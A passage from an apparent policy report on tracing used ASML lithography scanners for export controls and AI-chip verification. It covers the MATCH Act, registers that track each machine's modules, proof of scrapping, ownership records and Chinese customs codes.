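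It is hard to see who would act on that, since the administrator answers to a Chinese court and no customs officer sees the machine. The US rule would still affect companies outside China somewhat. One provision, General Prohibition 10, forbids anyone to service, finance or move an item knowing it was part of a violation, so a foreign engineer who knew about the auction would be taking a risk by installing the scanner.

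| Regime | NXT:1980Di, South Korea to China | Nikon NSR-S620D, Japan to China through Singapore | XT:1450, auction inside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably requires a licence, with refusal likely | Depends on overlay, buyer and end use | May require a licence, with little chance of enforcement |
| Netherlands | No control | No control | No control |
| Japan | No control | Permit to leave Japan if the model is on the list | No control |
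| South Korea | Probably no control | No control | No control |
| Taiwan | No control | No control | No control |

### Gaps in the current rules

The largest gap for an AI agreement is older immersion scanners, which fall outside the Dutch thresholds despite their fine resolution. CTS counted about 45 of them among China's imports. Chinese buyers of mature-chip equipment can look for more in any country where chipmakers have replaced their scanners.

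The Dutch and Japanese governments know the scanner makers well, but neither has authority over a dealer in a third country such as Singapore or Malaysia. US law can apply to the dealer on paper, but it deters a large company that depends on US customers and suppliers much more than a small firm that sells one scanner and then closes.

In-country transfers are almost uncontrolled in practice. Only the United States claims authority over them, and it learns of a sale only if the seller applies for a licence or someone reports it. The rules also depend on how the buyer intends to use the tool. A fab that buys a scanner to make car chips and moves it to an AI chip line two years later may need a new US licence for the move, but no outside seller is involved who might refuse to go ahead.

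The control lists generally cover components "specially designed" for a controlled machine, so a seller cannot legally avoid the rules just by shipping a scanner in pieces. But a module that also fits an uncontrolled model may not count as specially designed, and ASML's product lines share many parts across models. The American Enterprise Institute researchers want controls on vital components, but only after controls on complete tools.

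Tools that shipped before the rules existed may never have had an export licence. ASML introduced the NXT:1980 models in 2015, and the Dutch government began licensing their export in September 2024. During those nine years, most of these machines shipped without a Dutch document stating who would use them or whether the owner could resell them. New rules can still restrict what happens to those machines.

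### What the MATCH Act would change

The MATCH Act is a US bill that would pressure allies to adopt controls as strict as American ones, and extend US jurisdiction if they refuse. The House version dates from 2 April 2026 (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April. The Senate version dates from 13 April (U.S. Senate, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, 2026). In November, senators pursued it as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

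Neither version mentions used tools, but both would cover them. The Senate bill applies to "all deep ultraviolet immersion photolithography machines", which would include a 2008 XT:1700Fi as well as a new scanner. The committee's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), has much the same effect because it cites entries in the US control list. It cites one entry for less capable lithography tools but omits one of that entry's technical conditions, apparently the one on overlay.

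Both versions would require licences for exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of these machines to any destination in China, and officials would normally refuse to grant them. The only broad exception is for existing foreign-owned fabs, such as Samsung's plant in Xi'an, which would lose the exception if it passed to a Chinese owner.

The House and Senate versions of the bill differ on the resale of a used Dutch scanner that is in South Korea. The US government would first ask each "allied supplier country", meaning any friendly country that makes covered equipment, to adopt matching controls. If a country refused, the Senate version would extend US control to equipment "exported from" it. The House version covers equipment "exported or re-exported" from it, which describes the used trade much better.

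If the Netherlands refused to adopt matching controls, the Senate wording could cover the resale to China of a scanner that ASML shipped to South Korea in 2016, because the scanner was exported from the Netherlands. This would depend on how the Commerce Department wrote the regulations. If the Netherlands did adopt matching controls, they would need to cover only equipment under Dutch jurisdiction, which the scanner in South Korea is not. South Korea would have to match the controls as well. It probably counts as an allied supplier country because Korean firms make other kinds of chipmaking equipment, and Singapore and Malaysia may count because US toolmakers have factories there. A country with dealers but no equipment industry would not count, so a scanner could still pass through it unless existing US rules applied.

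The House and Senate versions define servicing identically, and the definition includes installation, calibration, repair, refurbishing, software updates and training. Starting a used scanner in a new fab involves nearly all of these. The Senate bill would have officials refuse licences for servicing covered machines anywhere in China, with an exception for foreign-owned fabs. The House version would also require a licence across China, but would set a policy of refusal only for advanced fabs, some named companies and Chinese toolmakers.

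American Enterprise Institute researchers say that DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that without ASML's work, yields in Chinese fabs would fall within 12 to 18 months. Yields would probably fall sooner on a used machine, because its buyer needs ASML's help at once.

| Gap | Senate bill | House committee version |
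|---|---|---|
| Older immersion scanners | Covers all of them | Appears to cover all of them |
| Dry ArF scanners | Restricts them mainly by buyer | Restricts them mainly by buyer |
| Third-country sellers | Uncertain, since it refers to equipment exported from an ally | Covers re-export from allies that don't match the controls |
| In-country transfers | Requires a licence, with a policy of refusal | Requires a licence, with a presumption of refusal |
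| Parts | Covers components | Covers components |
| Machines already in China | Restricts servicing and resale, with no duty to report where they are | Restricts servicing and resale, with no duty to report where they are |

A dealer with an immersion scanner in stock could sell and ship it well before the extended US controls took effect. The Senate bill gives allies 150 days, with a possible extension of 90, and the House version gives them 240 days, with a possible extension of 60. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the controls would take effect between 30 May and 27 October 2027. The House version would also expire after five years, when many of the scanners it covers would still be working.

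### Where the bill stands

Congress was close to passing the MATCH Act in early December 2026 but had not yet done so. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that House and Senate leaders had approved attaching it to the final defence package. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century. The last lawmaker who needed to agree, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, had done so. Eastland's unnamed sources said the bill had changed only minimally.

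The final text was not yet public. For used tools, the wording on re-exports and any exception for mature chips matter a lot. The White House had reportedly asked congressional staff to exempt equipment for older chip generations, according to Amuse on X. Such an exception might allow the sale of the NXT:1980Di to the car-chip maker, which could later use it for something else.

Dutch opposition could also weaken the law in practice. The Dutch foreign minister said on 25 November that his government was working to stop the bill (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The Dutch trade minister has said that if it passes, his government will ask the Trump administration not to enforce it.

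### Arguments for and against, as they affect resale

Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports the argument of the bill's supporters that present controls focus too much on individual fabs. The argument is a good one for resale inside China, because a company such as SMIC can buy equipment for an older fab and move it to an advanced one. A restriction on the whole company and its affiliates would cover the tool in either fab.

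A countrywide rule would also be simpler for dealers in used tools. Under the present rules, a dealer has to know the scanner's overlay and US content, who owns the buyer, and what the buyer makes. Under the MATCH Act, the dealer would mostly need to know that the machine is an immersion scanner and that it is going to China. Sellers would make fewer honest mistakes and would find it harder to pass off deliberate violations as mistakes.

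The Dutch government objects to the United States deciding what Dutch companies may sell, and prefers to judge sales case by case. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, similarly says in Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA* that allies should agree on export controls together and not have them imposed. ASML would probably obey a US rule because it has so much to lose, but catching a small dealer in used tools depends on customs officers and police in the dealer's own country, and governments that object to the rule have less reason to help.

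The servicing ban might also make machines harder to trace. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites the pseudonymous analyst Lithos Graphein, who expects that China would hand maintenance to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company that could hire ASML's local staff and take machines apart to learn from them. ASML would then know much less about where the machines are and what condition they are in. However, a covert fab would avoid ASML anyway, so inspectors would mainly lose information about ordinary owners.

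The same article warns that China, which makes about two-thirds of the world's mature 28 nm chips, could not expand that output without new DUV machines. If the ban worked, Chinese chipmakers would compete for the scanners already in the country, and domestic resale would become more frequent and more profitable. The ban would make those sales illegal under US law but would give no one outside China a way to see them.

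US industry groups raised a different objection in October, warning senators that technical definitions in a statute go out of date. The bill partly addresses this by having officials review the list of equipment every year and allowing them to add to it. Removing immersion scanners would be harder, because the Senate version names them as part of the list's minimum contents.

Amuse on X argues that the bill would also prevent useful bargains. In its hypothetical example, the Dutch prime minister offers to stop servicing the best scanners at several advanced Chinese plants, share intelligence about end users and let Washington verify the results. In return, he asks to keep licensing sales to older factories case by case. Although the newsletter's aim is to protect presidential power rather than to improve tracing, inspectors could learn more about used scanners from such a deal than from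 a ban. A licence application names the machine, the buyer and the intended use, and the government can attach a condition on resale. Under a general policy of refusal, few sellers would apply, and both sides would have reason to hide any sales that continued.

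## Identifying a tool after refurbishment, upgrading or dismantling

An export licence or a treaty register can refer to a particular scanner only if an inspector can recognise that scanner years later. This is easy while the machine stays intact but becomes difficult once owners swap modules between machines.

### How to tell one scanner from another

The best starting point for tracing a machine is the serial number, which the vendor puts on a nameplate with the model and year. The vendor's files link this number to the first customer, the delivery date and the original specification. However, these records describe the machine as it left the factory, and anyone can unscrew a nameplate and fix it to another machine.

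A configuration record holds more detail. Moov's *ASML TWINSCAN XT:1400E* lists the laser model, software release and wafer size of a dry scanner from 2005, and marks dozens of optional features yes or no. An inspector could use such a record to check that a machine matches its papers, but not to identify an individual machine, because chipmakers often order several scanners with the same configuration for one production line. Records can also contain mistakes. The model description on this page is for a different ASML scanner, the XT:400E, an i-line machine for features of 350 nm and larger.

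Vendors almost certainly keep serial numbers for the major modules too, because an engineer who orders a replacement needs to know exactly which module is in the machine. These modules are the projection lens, the wafer stages that carry the wafer under it, the laser, and the frame that holds everything in position. Vendors don't publish their numbering systems.

Sellers rarely publish any of these numbers. Bridgetronic's *ASML Twinscan XT 1250 D Scanner*, a listing on a used-equipment site, gives the type of wafer stage, which many machines share. Bridgetronic's *ASML Twinscan XT 1950 Hi Scanner* lists an immersion scanner with the same resolution, overlay and speed as the XT:1950Hi on Moov's site, and both come with a hard disk. Those figures are standard for the model, so only ASML's serial number would show whether the two listings describe the same machine.

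### What refurbishment and repair change

ASML does not make clear whether each PAS 5500 it rebuilds gets its own modules back. Other evidence suggests that the machines often don't. Powers writes that ASML buys outdated models partly to upgrade their modules for use in newer models. In its 2025 annual report, ASML gives a reuse rate of 90 percent for parts that come back from customers and its own factories.

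Many changes to a machine happen in its fab, without refurbishment. ASML's *Presentation Investor Relations Q4 FY 2024* (2025) reports €6.5 billion of sales from servicing and upgrading installed machines in 2024.

The table shows what usually happens to each module. No vendor publishes how often modules are exchanged, so the middle column is partly inferred from listings and from how the machines work.

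| Module or record | What usually happens to it | Value as proof of identity |
|---|---|---|
| Nameplate | Stays on the frame unless someone moves it | Weak, because it is easy to copy |
| Frame | Stays for the life of the machine | Good, but a frame alone can't print anything |
| Projection lens | Stays, with adjustments, unless damaged | Strong |
| Wafer stages | Engineers repair, exchange or upgrade them | Moderate, if someone records each exchange |
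| Laser | Its main parts wear out, and owners sell lasers separately | Poor |
| Computer and disk | Owners replace old electronics, and the disk may be missing | Poor, because data is easy to copy |
| Configuration record | Changes with each upgrade | Useful only alongside serial numbers |

The laser is the clearest example of a module that gets separated from its machine. CAE Online's *Used ASML XT 760F #9305673 for sale* offers a KrF scanner from 2006 without its laser. Scanners of the same model can also have lasers from different companies. Moov lists one XT:1700Fi with a laser from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, and another with a laser from Gigaphoton, a Japanese company.

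### A worked example

Suppose there are three immersion scanners of the same model. Scanner A makes car chips, Scanner B works but its owner no longer needs it, and Scanner C has a ruined lens and has stood idle for years.

A dealer buys tool B and breaks it up. The owner of tool A buys B's wafer stages, which are in better condition than A's. The owner of tool C buys B's lens and gets C working again. The dealer sends what is left of B to a scrapyard and obtains a certificate.

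A register that lists only machine serial numbers now shows A in use, B scrapped and C idle. The inventory balances, since an inspector would find the two remaining machines. But the register shows one working scanner when there are two. It also has no entry for A's old stages, which someone could use to repair yet another machine.

The error would be worse if C's owner had declared C scrapped when its lens failed. The register would then list both B and C as scrapped, and inspectors would have no reason to visit the building that housed a working scanner made from the two.

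A parent-and-component register avoids this by giving each major module its own entry. The entry names the machine that holds the module (its parent) and is updated whenever the module is exchanged. A module without a parent must have a known location and owner, or proof that it was destroyed.

| Module | Before | After | What an inspector would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens A | In A | In A | Nothing |
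| Lens B | In B | In C | Is C working again? |
| Lens C | In C, ruined | Loose | Where is it, and could anyone repair it? |
| Stages A | In A | Loose | Who has them? |
| Stages B | In B | In A | Has A's overlay improved? |
| Stages C | In C | In C | Nothing |
| Frame A | In A | In A | Nothing |
| Frame B | In B | Scrapped | Who saw it destroyed? |
| Frame C | In C | In C | Nothing |

The register also puts a limit on the number of scanners that anyone could assemble:

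possible scanners = the smallest of (usable lenses, sets of stages, frames)

In the example, there are two usable lenses, three sets of stages and two frames, so the limit is two tools. If someone could repair lens C and the scrapyard had kept frame B, the limit would be three. This limit would be more useful to a verification body than the number of nameplates.

A database recording the lens, stages and frame of about 1,500 ASML immersion scanners would be small, with about 4,500 entries plus spare modules. Checking the entries would be harder, because an inspector may have to stop a machine and remove its covers to read a number inside. Dishonest owners could also forge a module's history, as has happened with aircraft parts.

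### Which module should carry the legal identity

A tool's legal identity should attach to a module that a cheater needs and can't copy or easily replace. The projection lens fits best. It sets the numerical aperture, which determines whether a machine can do immersion lithography. Converting a dry scanner into an immersion scanner would require a different lens, and a register of lenses would include it.

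Immersion lenses also come from very few companies. The German firm Zeiss makes them for ASML, and Nikon makes its own. If Zeiss and ASML cooperated, Zeiss's production records could be used to check ASML's count of scanners. New Chinese suppliers could eventually weaken this argument. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reports plans to build about five Chinese immersion scanners in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, but the machines still rely on critical foreign components, notably from Japan.

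Every lens distorts light slightly, and engineers measure these distortions, called aberrations, in nanometres. The Moov listing for the XT:1700Fi with the Gigaphoton laser gives 0.65 nm for spherical aberration, 1.18 nm for coma and 0.53 nm for astigmatism. An inspector could also compare such figures with earlier measurements to see whether the lens is the same one.

This fingerprint can change, however. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*, that model has a built-in sensor to measure aberrations, and manipulators on the lens elements to correct them. ASML (2011) announced an option called FlexWave that reduces the lens's aberration fingerprint. An owner could use the same controls to disguise a lens, and lenses also change with age. There seems to be no published test of whether engineers can recognise an individual lens after ten years of use and adjustment. The measurements could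 expose a crude substitution, but identification would have to rely mainly on the serial number.

Wafer stages are a weaker choice for identifying a tool because owners have good reasons to exchange them. The exchange is hard to do well. Asia Times cites a Chinese columnist, writing as Chengwa, who warns that removing a stage without factory calibration can ruin a scanner's performance. But a fab that succeeds has a better machine, and the old stages can be used elsewhere.

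The best argument for identifying a machine by its frame is that the frame rarely moves and usually carries the nameplate. Banks, insurers and courts already use the machine's serial number, for example when a chipmaker pledges a scanner as security for a loan. If a scanner's legal identity moved with its lens, replacing the lens could legally turn the bank's collateral into a different machine. The simplest solution is to keep the machine's serial number for ownership and count lenses for the treaty. Anyone who moved a lens between frames would have to report it, as they would a sale.

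### What is known about the parts trade

In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese fabs had upgraded their scanners. According to a summary, Fudzilla's *China upgrades ASML kit to get around US controls* (2025), fabs making smartphone and AI chips bought better wafer stages, lenses and sensors on the secondary market. The fabs had the parts shipped in from abroad, and third-party engineers installed them.

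The claims come from unnamed people familiar with the matter. Other summaries, including OODA Loop's, rest on the same report, so they do not confirm it independently. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* adds that some parts came from tools dismantled outside China. It names SMIC as one of the fabs involved, while Fudzilla writes that it is unclear whether SMIC and Huawei both obtained the full set of upgrades. Neither summary gives the number of scanners, the size of the improvement or the sellers' names.

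The summaries also differ on the optics. Fudzilla refers to "lenses" and Tom's Hardware to "optical elements", which could mean smaller parts than a projection lens. If fabs are exchanging whole projection lenses, lenses move between machines more often than assumed in the argument for using them to identify tools. A lens register would still work, but there would be more transfers to record and more chances to miss one.

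ASML responded that it complies with the law and does not support upgrades beyond what the law permits. That doesn't contradict the report, since the engineers who did the work were not ASML's.

The Reuters investigation *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype EUV machine in a Shenzhen laboratory. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that a team of former ASML engineers completed it in early 2025. They said it generates EUV light but has not produced working chips.

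The same two people said the project salvages components from older ASML machines and buys parts from ASML's suppliers through secondhand markets. Networks of intermediary companies sometimes hide the final buyer. One of them and another source said the prototype also uses export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, Canon said it was not aware of such reports, and Huawei and the Chinese authorities did not respond.

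Reuters reviewed listings on Alibaba Auction, a Chinese online platform, and found that auctions in China had sold older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. This is the firmest evidence in the article because it doesn't depend on unnamed sources. It shows that people in China can buy such equipment openly, but Reuters does not name the models or buyers or connect these sales to the prototype.

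TechSpot, relaying an analysis by Tom's Hardware, calls the prototype a nonfunctional patchwork of scavenged components. Reuters calls it operational because it produces light, but both outlets report that it has made no chips.

It is also unclear whether the "older ASML machines" were EUV or DUV models, though DUV is more likely because ASML told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV system to a customer in China. Reuters' sources said a team of about 100 recent graduates takes apart and reassembles components from both kinds of machine. Some of the scanners that inspectors can't find may therefore be in pieces in laboratories rather than printing wafers in a hidden fab. An inspector would need module records to tell the difference.

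### Upgrades that cross a threshold without a sale

Refurbishment is not the only way for a scanner to cross an overlay threshold. Its owner can also upgrade it in the fab, without selling it. The possible improvement is large. Bits&Chips reports that the overlay error of ASML's NXT machines fell from 3 nm on the NXT:1950i to 1.4 nm on the NXT:2000i. The Dutch and US limit for the wider group of controlled scanners is 2.4 nm. If the figures use the same measure, the owner of an NXT:1950i would need to reduce its error by only a fifth to reach the limit:

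(3 − 2.4) ÷ 3 = 20%

ASML itself has sold such improvements. When it introduced the NXT:1980Di, ASML (2015) said that engineers could upgrade every NXT:1970Ci to the new model's performance in the customer's fab, and that earlier NXT models could also be upgraded. In 2011, a package of new hardware and software raised the NXT:1950i's output by 15 to 20 percent. According to Fudzilla, ASML is not allowed to improve the overlay or speed of scanners in China by more than one percent, so it could not legally sell an upgrade as large as the 2011 one to a fab there. An independent engineer with the right parts faces no such contract or licence check unless the parts cross a border where officials recognise them.

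Some upgrades leave almost no physical trace. American Enterprise Institute researchers note that a US rule of December 2024 restricted software that could unlock DUV tools for multi-patterning. A software change would not alter any serial number. New hardware is easier to find, but Tom's Hardware points out that a like-for-like replacement is hard to distinguish from an upgrade. A more accurate stage may look the same as the worn one it replaces, so a component register should include each module's exact version as well as its serial number.

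The upgraded machine would still have its old nameplate. Its owner could later export it as an NXT:1950i, and a customs officer could not measure the scanner's overlay while it was in crates.

Even without an upgrade, the overlay value assigned to a scanner depends on which figure officials use. ASML announced that the NXT:1980Di had demonstrated 1.2 nm overlay on the same wafer holder, which is better than the 1.5 nm limit for the most tightly controlled models. The Dutch government nevertheless put it in the less restricted group, probably because the rule refers to the guaranteed specification rather than the best result. Nearly identical models can also face different rules. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci* describes that scanner as similar to the NXT:1970Ci, which needs a Dutch licence. Tom's Hardware thinks ASML could still sell the NXT:1965Ci to China, but is not sure the company has all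 the components.

Inspectors could measure overlay on a test wafer, but an owner could adjust the machine to perform badly during the test. Tracing every immersion scanner avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on measured overlay.

### What proof of scrapping would have to show

A dispute over EUV machines in June 2026 shows why retired tools need evidence too. According to DutchNews (2026), US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's executives that Washington believed an EUV system could be operating in China. ASML denied shipping any EUV system or specially designed component there. The US government did not publish evidence of a complete machine. Liu (2026) reports in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that some industry observers ridiculed the idea, given that each system weighs about 180 tonnes.

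ASML could answer the claim with a full count of its EUV systems. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* cites a Bloomberg account of an internal presentation, which lists 314 EUV systems in operation and 26 retired, with none in China. The same article, reposted on SoylentNews, says that EUV scanners communicate continuously with ASML and that customers can't move one without its help. According to AI Directory, ASML's chief executive has said every EUV machine is either in monitored use or has been dismantled and returned.

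That is much better evidence than exists for DUV scanners, but it is still weakest on the 26 retired machines. The count comes from ASML, which has an interest in the answer, and there is no public sign that an outside body has checked it. US officials also told Bloomberg that their information concerned equipment associated with EUV systems, including special equipment for transporting them, and a count of complete machines can't show where parts or related equipment went.

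Proof that an immersion scanner has been dismantled should begin before anyone takes the machine apart. A witness independent of the owner and the scrapyard would record the serial numbers of the machine and its lens, stages and frame, and compare them with the register. A certificate that lists only the machine's number would not be enough. The dealer's certificate for scanner B was accurate for the frame, but its lens was still used to print wafers in scanner C.

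The witness would then have to see the lens destroyed or handed to the vendor. Breaking the large glass elements would be enough, because nobody could reassemble them to the accuracy that lithography needs. A photograph of the broken glass should show the serial number, and the witness should sign and date the record. A scrapyard's receipt for several tonnes of metal would be almost worthless as evidence, since the frame and covers account for most of the weight.

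Surviving modules would keep their entries in the register, listed under a new parent tool or a named holder. This would let owners keep selling stages and electronics, which legitimate machines need to stay running. But destroying a good lens costs its owner money, so the parties might have to compensate the owner or require the vendor to buy the lens back. Otherwise owners would have a reason to report a lens as broken and sell it privately.

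None of this helps with scanners that owners scrapped before the register began. If only one in twenty of the 260 or so ASML machines out of service was an immersion scanner, 13 lenses would lack proof of destruction, more than a strict agreement could allow to go missing. Until someone finds these lenses or documents their destruction, the verification body should count them as usable.

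## Reconstructing who has owned a tool

An inspector can identify a scanner from the serial number on its lens or frame, but the number doesn't show where the machine has been. Nobody keeps the full history of a resold tool, so the inspector has to assemble it from the files of companies and government offices that each dealt with the machine for a few years.

### Working from both ends

The immersion scanner in the earlier example went from a memory chipmaker to a leasing firm in 2018, then to a dealer, and finally to a company with no public profile.

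The inspector starts with ASML's shipment record, which should give the model, serial number, first customer and delivery address. The inspector then checks ASML's service and parts records. Each visit by an ASML engineer shows which building the machine was in that day. If the last visit to the memory plant was in November 2017, the scanner probably left after that.

The inspector can then trace the machine from the chipmaker's contract to the leasing firm, and from the leasing firm's contract to the dealer. At each sale, the inspector should ask the seller for proof that the machine left and the buyer for proof that it arrived. One person can forge a contract, but forging a matching contract, air waybill and set of acceptance tests takes the help of several firms.

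This search stops if an owner refuses to answer or has gone out of business. If inspectors have found the scanner, they can also work backwards from its present owner, through the installers and the freight company. The two partial histories may meet at the dealer. If they don't, inspectors should record the dates of the gap and not guess who had the machine.

### Who holds the papers

The periods in the table are rough, because record-keeping laws differ by country and some firms keep papers longer than they must.

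| Record | Who holds it | How far back it goes | What it misses | Who could compel its release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment record | Vendor | Probably the first delivery | Later sales | Dutch or Japanese authorities |
| Service and parts records | Vendor, independent engineers | Possibly decades at a vendor, a few years at a small firm | Repairs by the owner's staff | Authorities where the firm is based |
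| Sale and lease contracts | Sellers, buyers, lenders | Often five to ten years | Side agreements, other contracts in the same sale | Courts and tax offices in each country |
| Export licences | Export-control offices | The start of the control (2023 or 2024 for Dutch immersion scanners) | Shipments that needed no licence, domestic sales | Only the government that issued them |
| Customs entries | Customs offices, importers, customs brokers | Often five years or more | Domestic sales, and often the serial number | The customs office of each country |
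| Freight and insurance papers | Forwarders, airlines, insurers | A few years | Anything the shipper left off the packing list | Courts |
| Broker listings | Marketplaces, web archives | As long as someone saved the page | Owner, location and serial number | Nobody for public pages, a court for customer files |
| Auction notices | Auction houses, courts | Varies widely | Private sales, and often the winning bidder | Courts |

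The main difficulty is that old records may no longer exist. US export rules require companies to keep their records for five years, so a US firm that handled the 2018 sale could lawfully have thrown them away in 2023, and a verification body could not then recover them. The easiest useful step would be for governments to order vendors, dealers and lenders to preserve the records they still have, even before anyone agrees on who may read them.

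Chipmakers' own records may be sparse because cataloguing used parts is worth little to them. According to Namdar and Saénz, an engineer who improves yields can save a large chipmaker millions of dollars, while cataloguing a component for resale may bring in a few hundred. They also describe mistrust between traders and a fear that sensitive components will reach competitors. Owners will therefore resist handing over a scanner's settings or process data. An inspector tracing ownership doesn't need those, and could ask only for serial numbers, dates and addresses.

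No international body can currently compel anyone to release these papers. Dutch authorities could order ASML to open its files, but only Chinese authorities could do the same to a dealer in Shanghai. An agreement would have to require each state to collect records from its own companies and pass them on.

Listings and auction notices are useful mainly as leads. A page that advertised an XT:1700Fi in 2024 gives the inspector a marketplace to question, and its photographs may show a nameplate that the text doesn't mention, but the page doesn't prove who owned the tool.

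### What a customs entry shows

Customs entries are useful because a government holds them, but the international code for chipmaking machines, 8486.20, covers etching machines and furnaces as well as scanners.

Countries extend the code in very different ways. The United States and India use a single code for the whole group. Malaysia has 71 codes under the wider heading 8486, according to the tariff listing *半导体、集成电路或平板显示器制造用机器及装置;零件、附件*, and these divide machines by function, such as rapid heating or spin drying.

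China's codes are more precise. Its eight-digit code 8486.20.39 covers machines that project circuit patterns, apart from steppers. Two further digits divide these machines by light source. The tariff page *制造半导体器件或集成电路用的 I 线光刻机* gives 8486203910 for i-line machines, and JCtrans, a directory of freight companies, gives 8486203950 for EUV. The numbers between them probably cover KrF, dry ArF and immersion ArF. If so, Chinese customs can count the immersion scanners imported under the correct code. Outsiders can't count them separately, because China's public trade statistics stop at eight digits.

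Importers must declare the number of machines and their weight in kilograms. The weight is a useful check on the declared type of machine, since nobody could plausibly declare a 180-tonne EUV system as an i-line machine. The count is less reliable when a scanner arrives in several consignments, because the importer might declare some of the crates as parts.

China charges no duty on i-line or EUV machines from most trading partners, so an importer saves no duty by choosing the wrong code, and customs loses none if it misses the mistake. Export controls give people a stronger reason than tariffs to misdescribe a scanner.

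None of these codes separates used machines from new ones. China's import declaration has a field where the importer can mark goods as used, but the public statistics leave it out.

Chinese customs records both the country that made a machine and the country that shipped it, so a Dutch-built scanner that arrives from Seoul is Dutch by origin and Korean by shipment. To find used arrivals, an inspector could take the number of Dutch-made scanners that entered China in a year and subtract ASML's own deliveries there. Apart from differences in timing, the remainder would have come from other sellers. If the Centre for Technology and Statecraft (CTS) used customs figures sorted by origin, its estimate of 343 may also include some resold machines.

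Commercial firms also sell shipment records that name individual companies. *China Import Data for Semiconductor Manufacturing Machines Under HS Code 8486* advertises such records for China. An inspector could start from a name in these records, but buyers of the data can't easily check where it came from, and the named importer may only be a freight agent.

### China's rules for imported used machinery

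China regulates imports of used machinery (旧机电产品) separately, so its officials may hold records that other countries lack. 质检总局's *进口旧机电产品检验监督管理办法* (2015), issued by what was then the national quality-inspection agency, counts a machine as used in any of five cases:

- Someone has used it, beyond testing before first use, and it still works.
- Nobody has used it, but its quality guarantee period has run out.
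- Nobody has used it, but long storage has visibly worn its parts.
- It contains a mixture of old and new parts.
- Someone has refurbished it.

This definition suits scanners well. It covers a tool that ASML refurbished and sold with a new warranty, and apparently also a "new" PAS 5500 that ASML built around an old core. It would even cover a scanner that sat uninstalled in crates for years. The commerce ministry (商务部) uses the same definition in its general import rules, the *机电产品进口管理办法* (2008), so the two agencies should classify a machine the same way.

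Customs took over the inspections in 2018. Its officers check the goods at the port and again at their destination, and some high-risk goods also need an inspection before shipment. A destination check could help trace a machine, because it would place that machine at a particular site after it had cleared the port. But the inspections cover safety, hygiene, health and the environment, so a report is unlikely to record overlay or the lens's serial number.

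Some used machines also need an import licence. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *重点旧机电产品进口管理办法* (2008) requires one for "key" used machinery, meaning goods that could affect national security, public interests, health or the environment. The official list appears to consist mostly of heavy industrial, printing and textile equipment, so a scanner probably doesn't need this licence. China also has a separate list of used goods that it bars from import, *禁止进口的旧机电产品目录*, which includes picture-tube glass, gas cylinders and boilers. Scanners are evidently not on it, since Chinese chipmakers import them openly.

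China also issues some import licences only to monitor trade. Under the commerce ministry's (商务部) *机电产品自动进口许可实施办法* (2008), importers of listed machines must apply for one before clearing customs, whether the machine is new or used, bought or leased. If lithography tools are on the list, the ministry has a record of each import that is separate from customs records and includes leased scanners that a search for sales would miss.

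Goods can stay in a bonded zone without formally entering the country. The licence rules for key used machinery don't apply to a machine that enters such a zone from abroad until it moves into the rest of China. Some chip plants operate inside these zones, so a used machine could run there for years without such a licence. Customs supervises the zones, so it would still have a record of the machine.

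These records could serve as a second source for arrivals, but the Chinese government would be supplying the evidence about its own compliance, and an importer can avoid a used-goods inspection by declaring the machine as new. The records would be most useful when compared with files from abroad. If a Korean seller's papers showed that a scanner left for Wuxi and the Chinese records had no entry for it, the inspectors would know which machine to ask about.

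### A worked inventory balance

Suppose a verification body checks all the immersion scanners in one country, called Country X here, over one year. All the numbers are invented.

| Line | First count | After checks |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 120 | 120 |
| New arrivals | +14 | +14 |
| Used arrivals | +9 | +8 |
| Departures | −11 | −12 |
| Scrapped | −4 | −4 |
| Expected stock | 128 | 126 |
| Stock found | 123 | 125 |
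| Gap | 5 | 1 |

On the first count, five scanners are missing, which is the largest loss the strict agreement described earlier could tolerate. But the balance depends on 158 entries, and if only 1 percent of them were wrong, there would be one or two mistakes. The body therefore has to check the records before it accuses anyone.

A fab in Country X exported a scanner to Malaysia on 29 December, but the exporter's report didn't reach the register until January. The inspector obtains the Malaysian import entry and asks colleagues there to read the lens number at the new fab. The number matches, so there were 12 departures. Without that reading, the explanation for the gap would depend on the exporter's statement being true.

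A used scanner can be counted twice if both the dealer who imports it and the fab that later buys it report its arrival, for example in March and again in September. If both reports give the same lens number, the inspector deletes one of them. Different lens numbers would mean there are two machines, and the dealer's claim that both reports describe the same scanner would be wrong.

Suppose inspectors have visited fabs but not warehouses, and a leasing firm tells them that it has two scanners in crates near the airport. The inspectors would need to open the crates and read the numbers on the lenses, stages and frames, because a storage invoice shows only that someone rented the space.

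One scanner is still unaccounted for. The body compares lists of serial numbers and not just totals, so it knows the scanner belonged to a sensor maker that closed. It first checks whether anyone saw the scanner during the opening count. If the opening figure came from delivery records alone, the machine may have left years earlier. The body then asks the company's lender, the bankruptcy court and the last service firm for their papers, and gives the government of Country X a deadline to explain. If that fails, it asks to visit the old plant and any site the papers point to. It should report the scanner as missing only after those visits, and even then it has no proof that anyone used the machine to break the agreement.

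Comparing lists also reveals errors that cancel out in the totals. If one registered scanner were missing from Country X and inspectors had counted a smuggled, unregistered one in a fab there, the totals would still match.

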